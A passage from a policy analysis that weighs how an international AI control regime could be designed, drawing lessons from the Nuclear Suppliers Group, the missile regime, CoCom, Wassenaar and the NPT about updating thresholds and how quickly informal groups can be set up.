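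Another reply is that governments can start with a flawed regime and improve it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did this, but it did not add dual-use goods until 14 years after it published its original guidelines, when Iraq had already exploited the gap. The missile regime's members still have not agreed to change their 1987 threshold for drones. An AI regime could give every threshold an expiry date, so that no single member could keep an obsolete one in force. But under the consensus rule, any member could then end a useful control by refusing to renew it.

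Informal groups can also start faster than treaties. CoCom began work within weeks of its founding, and Japan and the Netherlands put their chip-equipment controls into force in the same year they reached their understanding with Washington. The NPT took effect 13 years after the IAEA was founded. But Wassenaar, which is also informal, took more than two years to set up because its founders had to reach terms with Russia. Speed seems to depend more on having few members who already agree than on avoiding a treaty. The five chip-making governments might meet that condition, but a bargain with China over model weights would probably be slow with or without a treaty.
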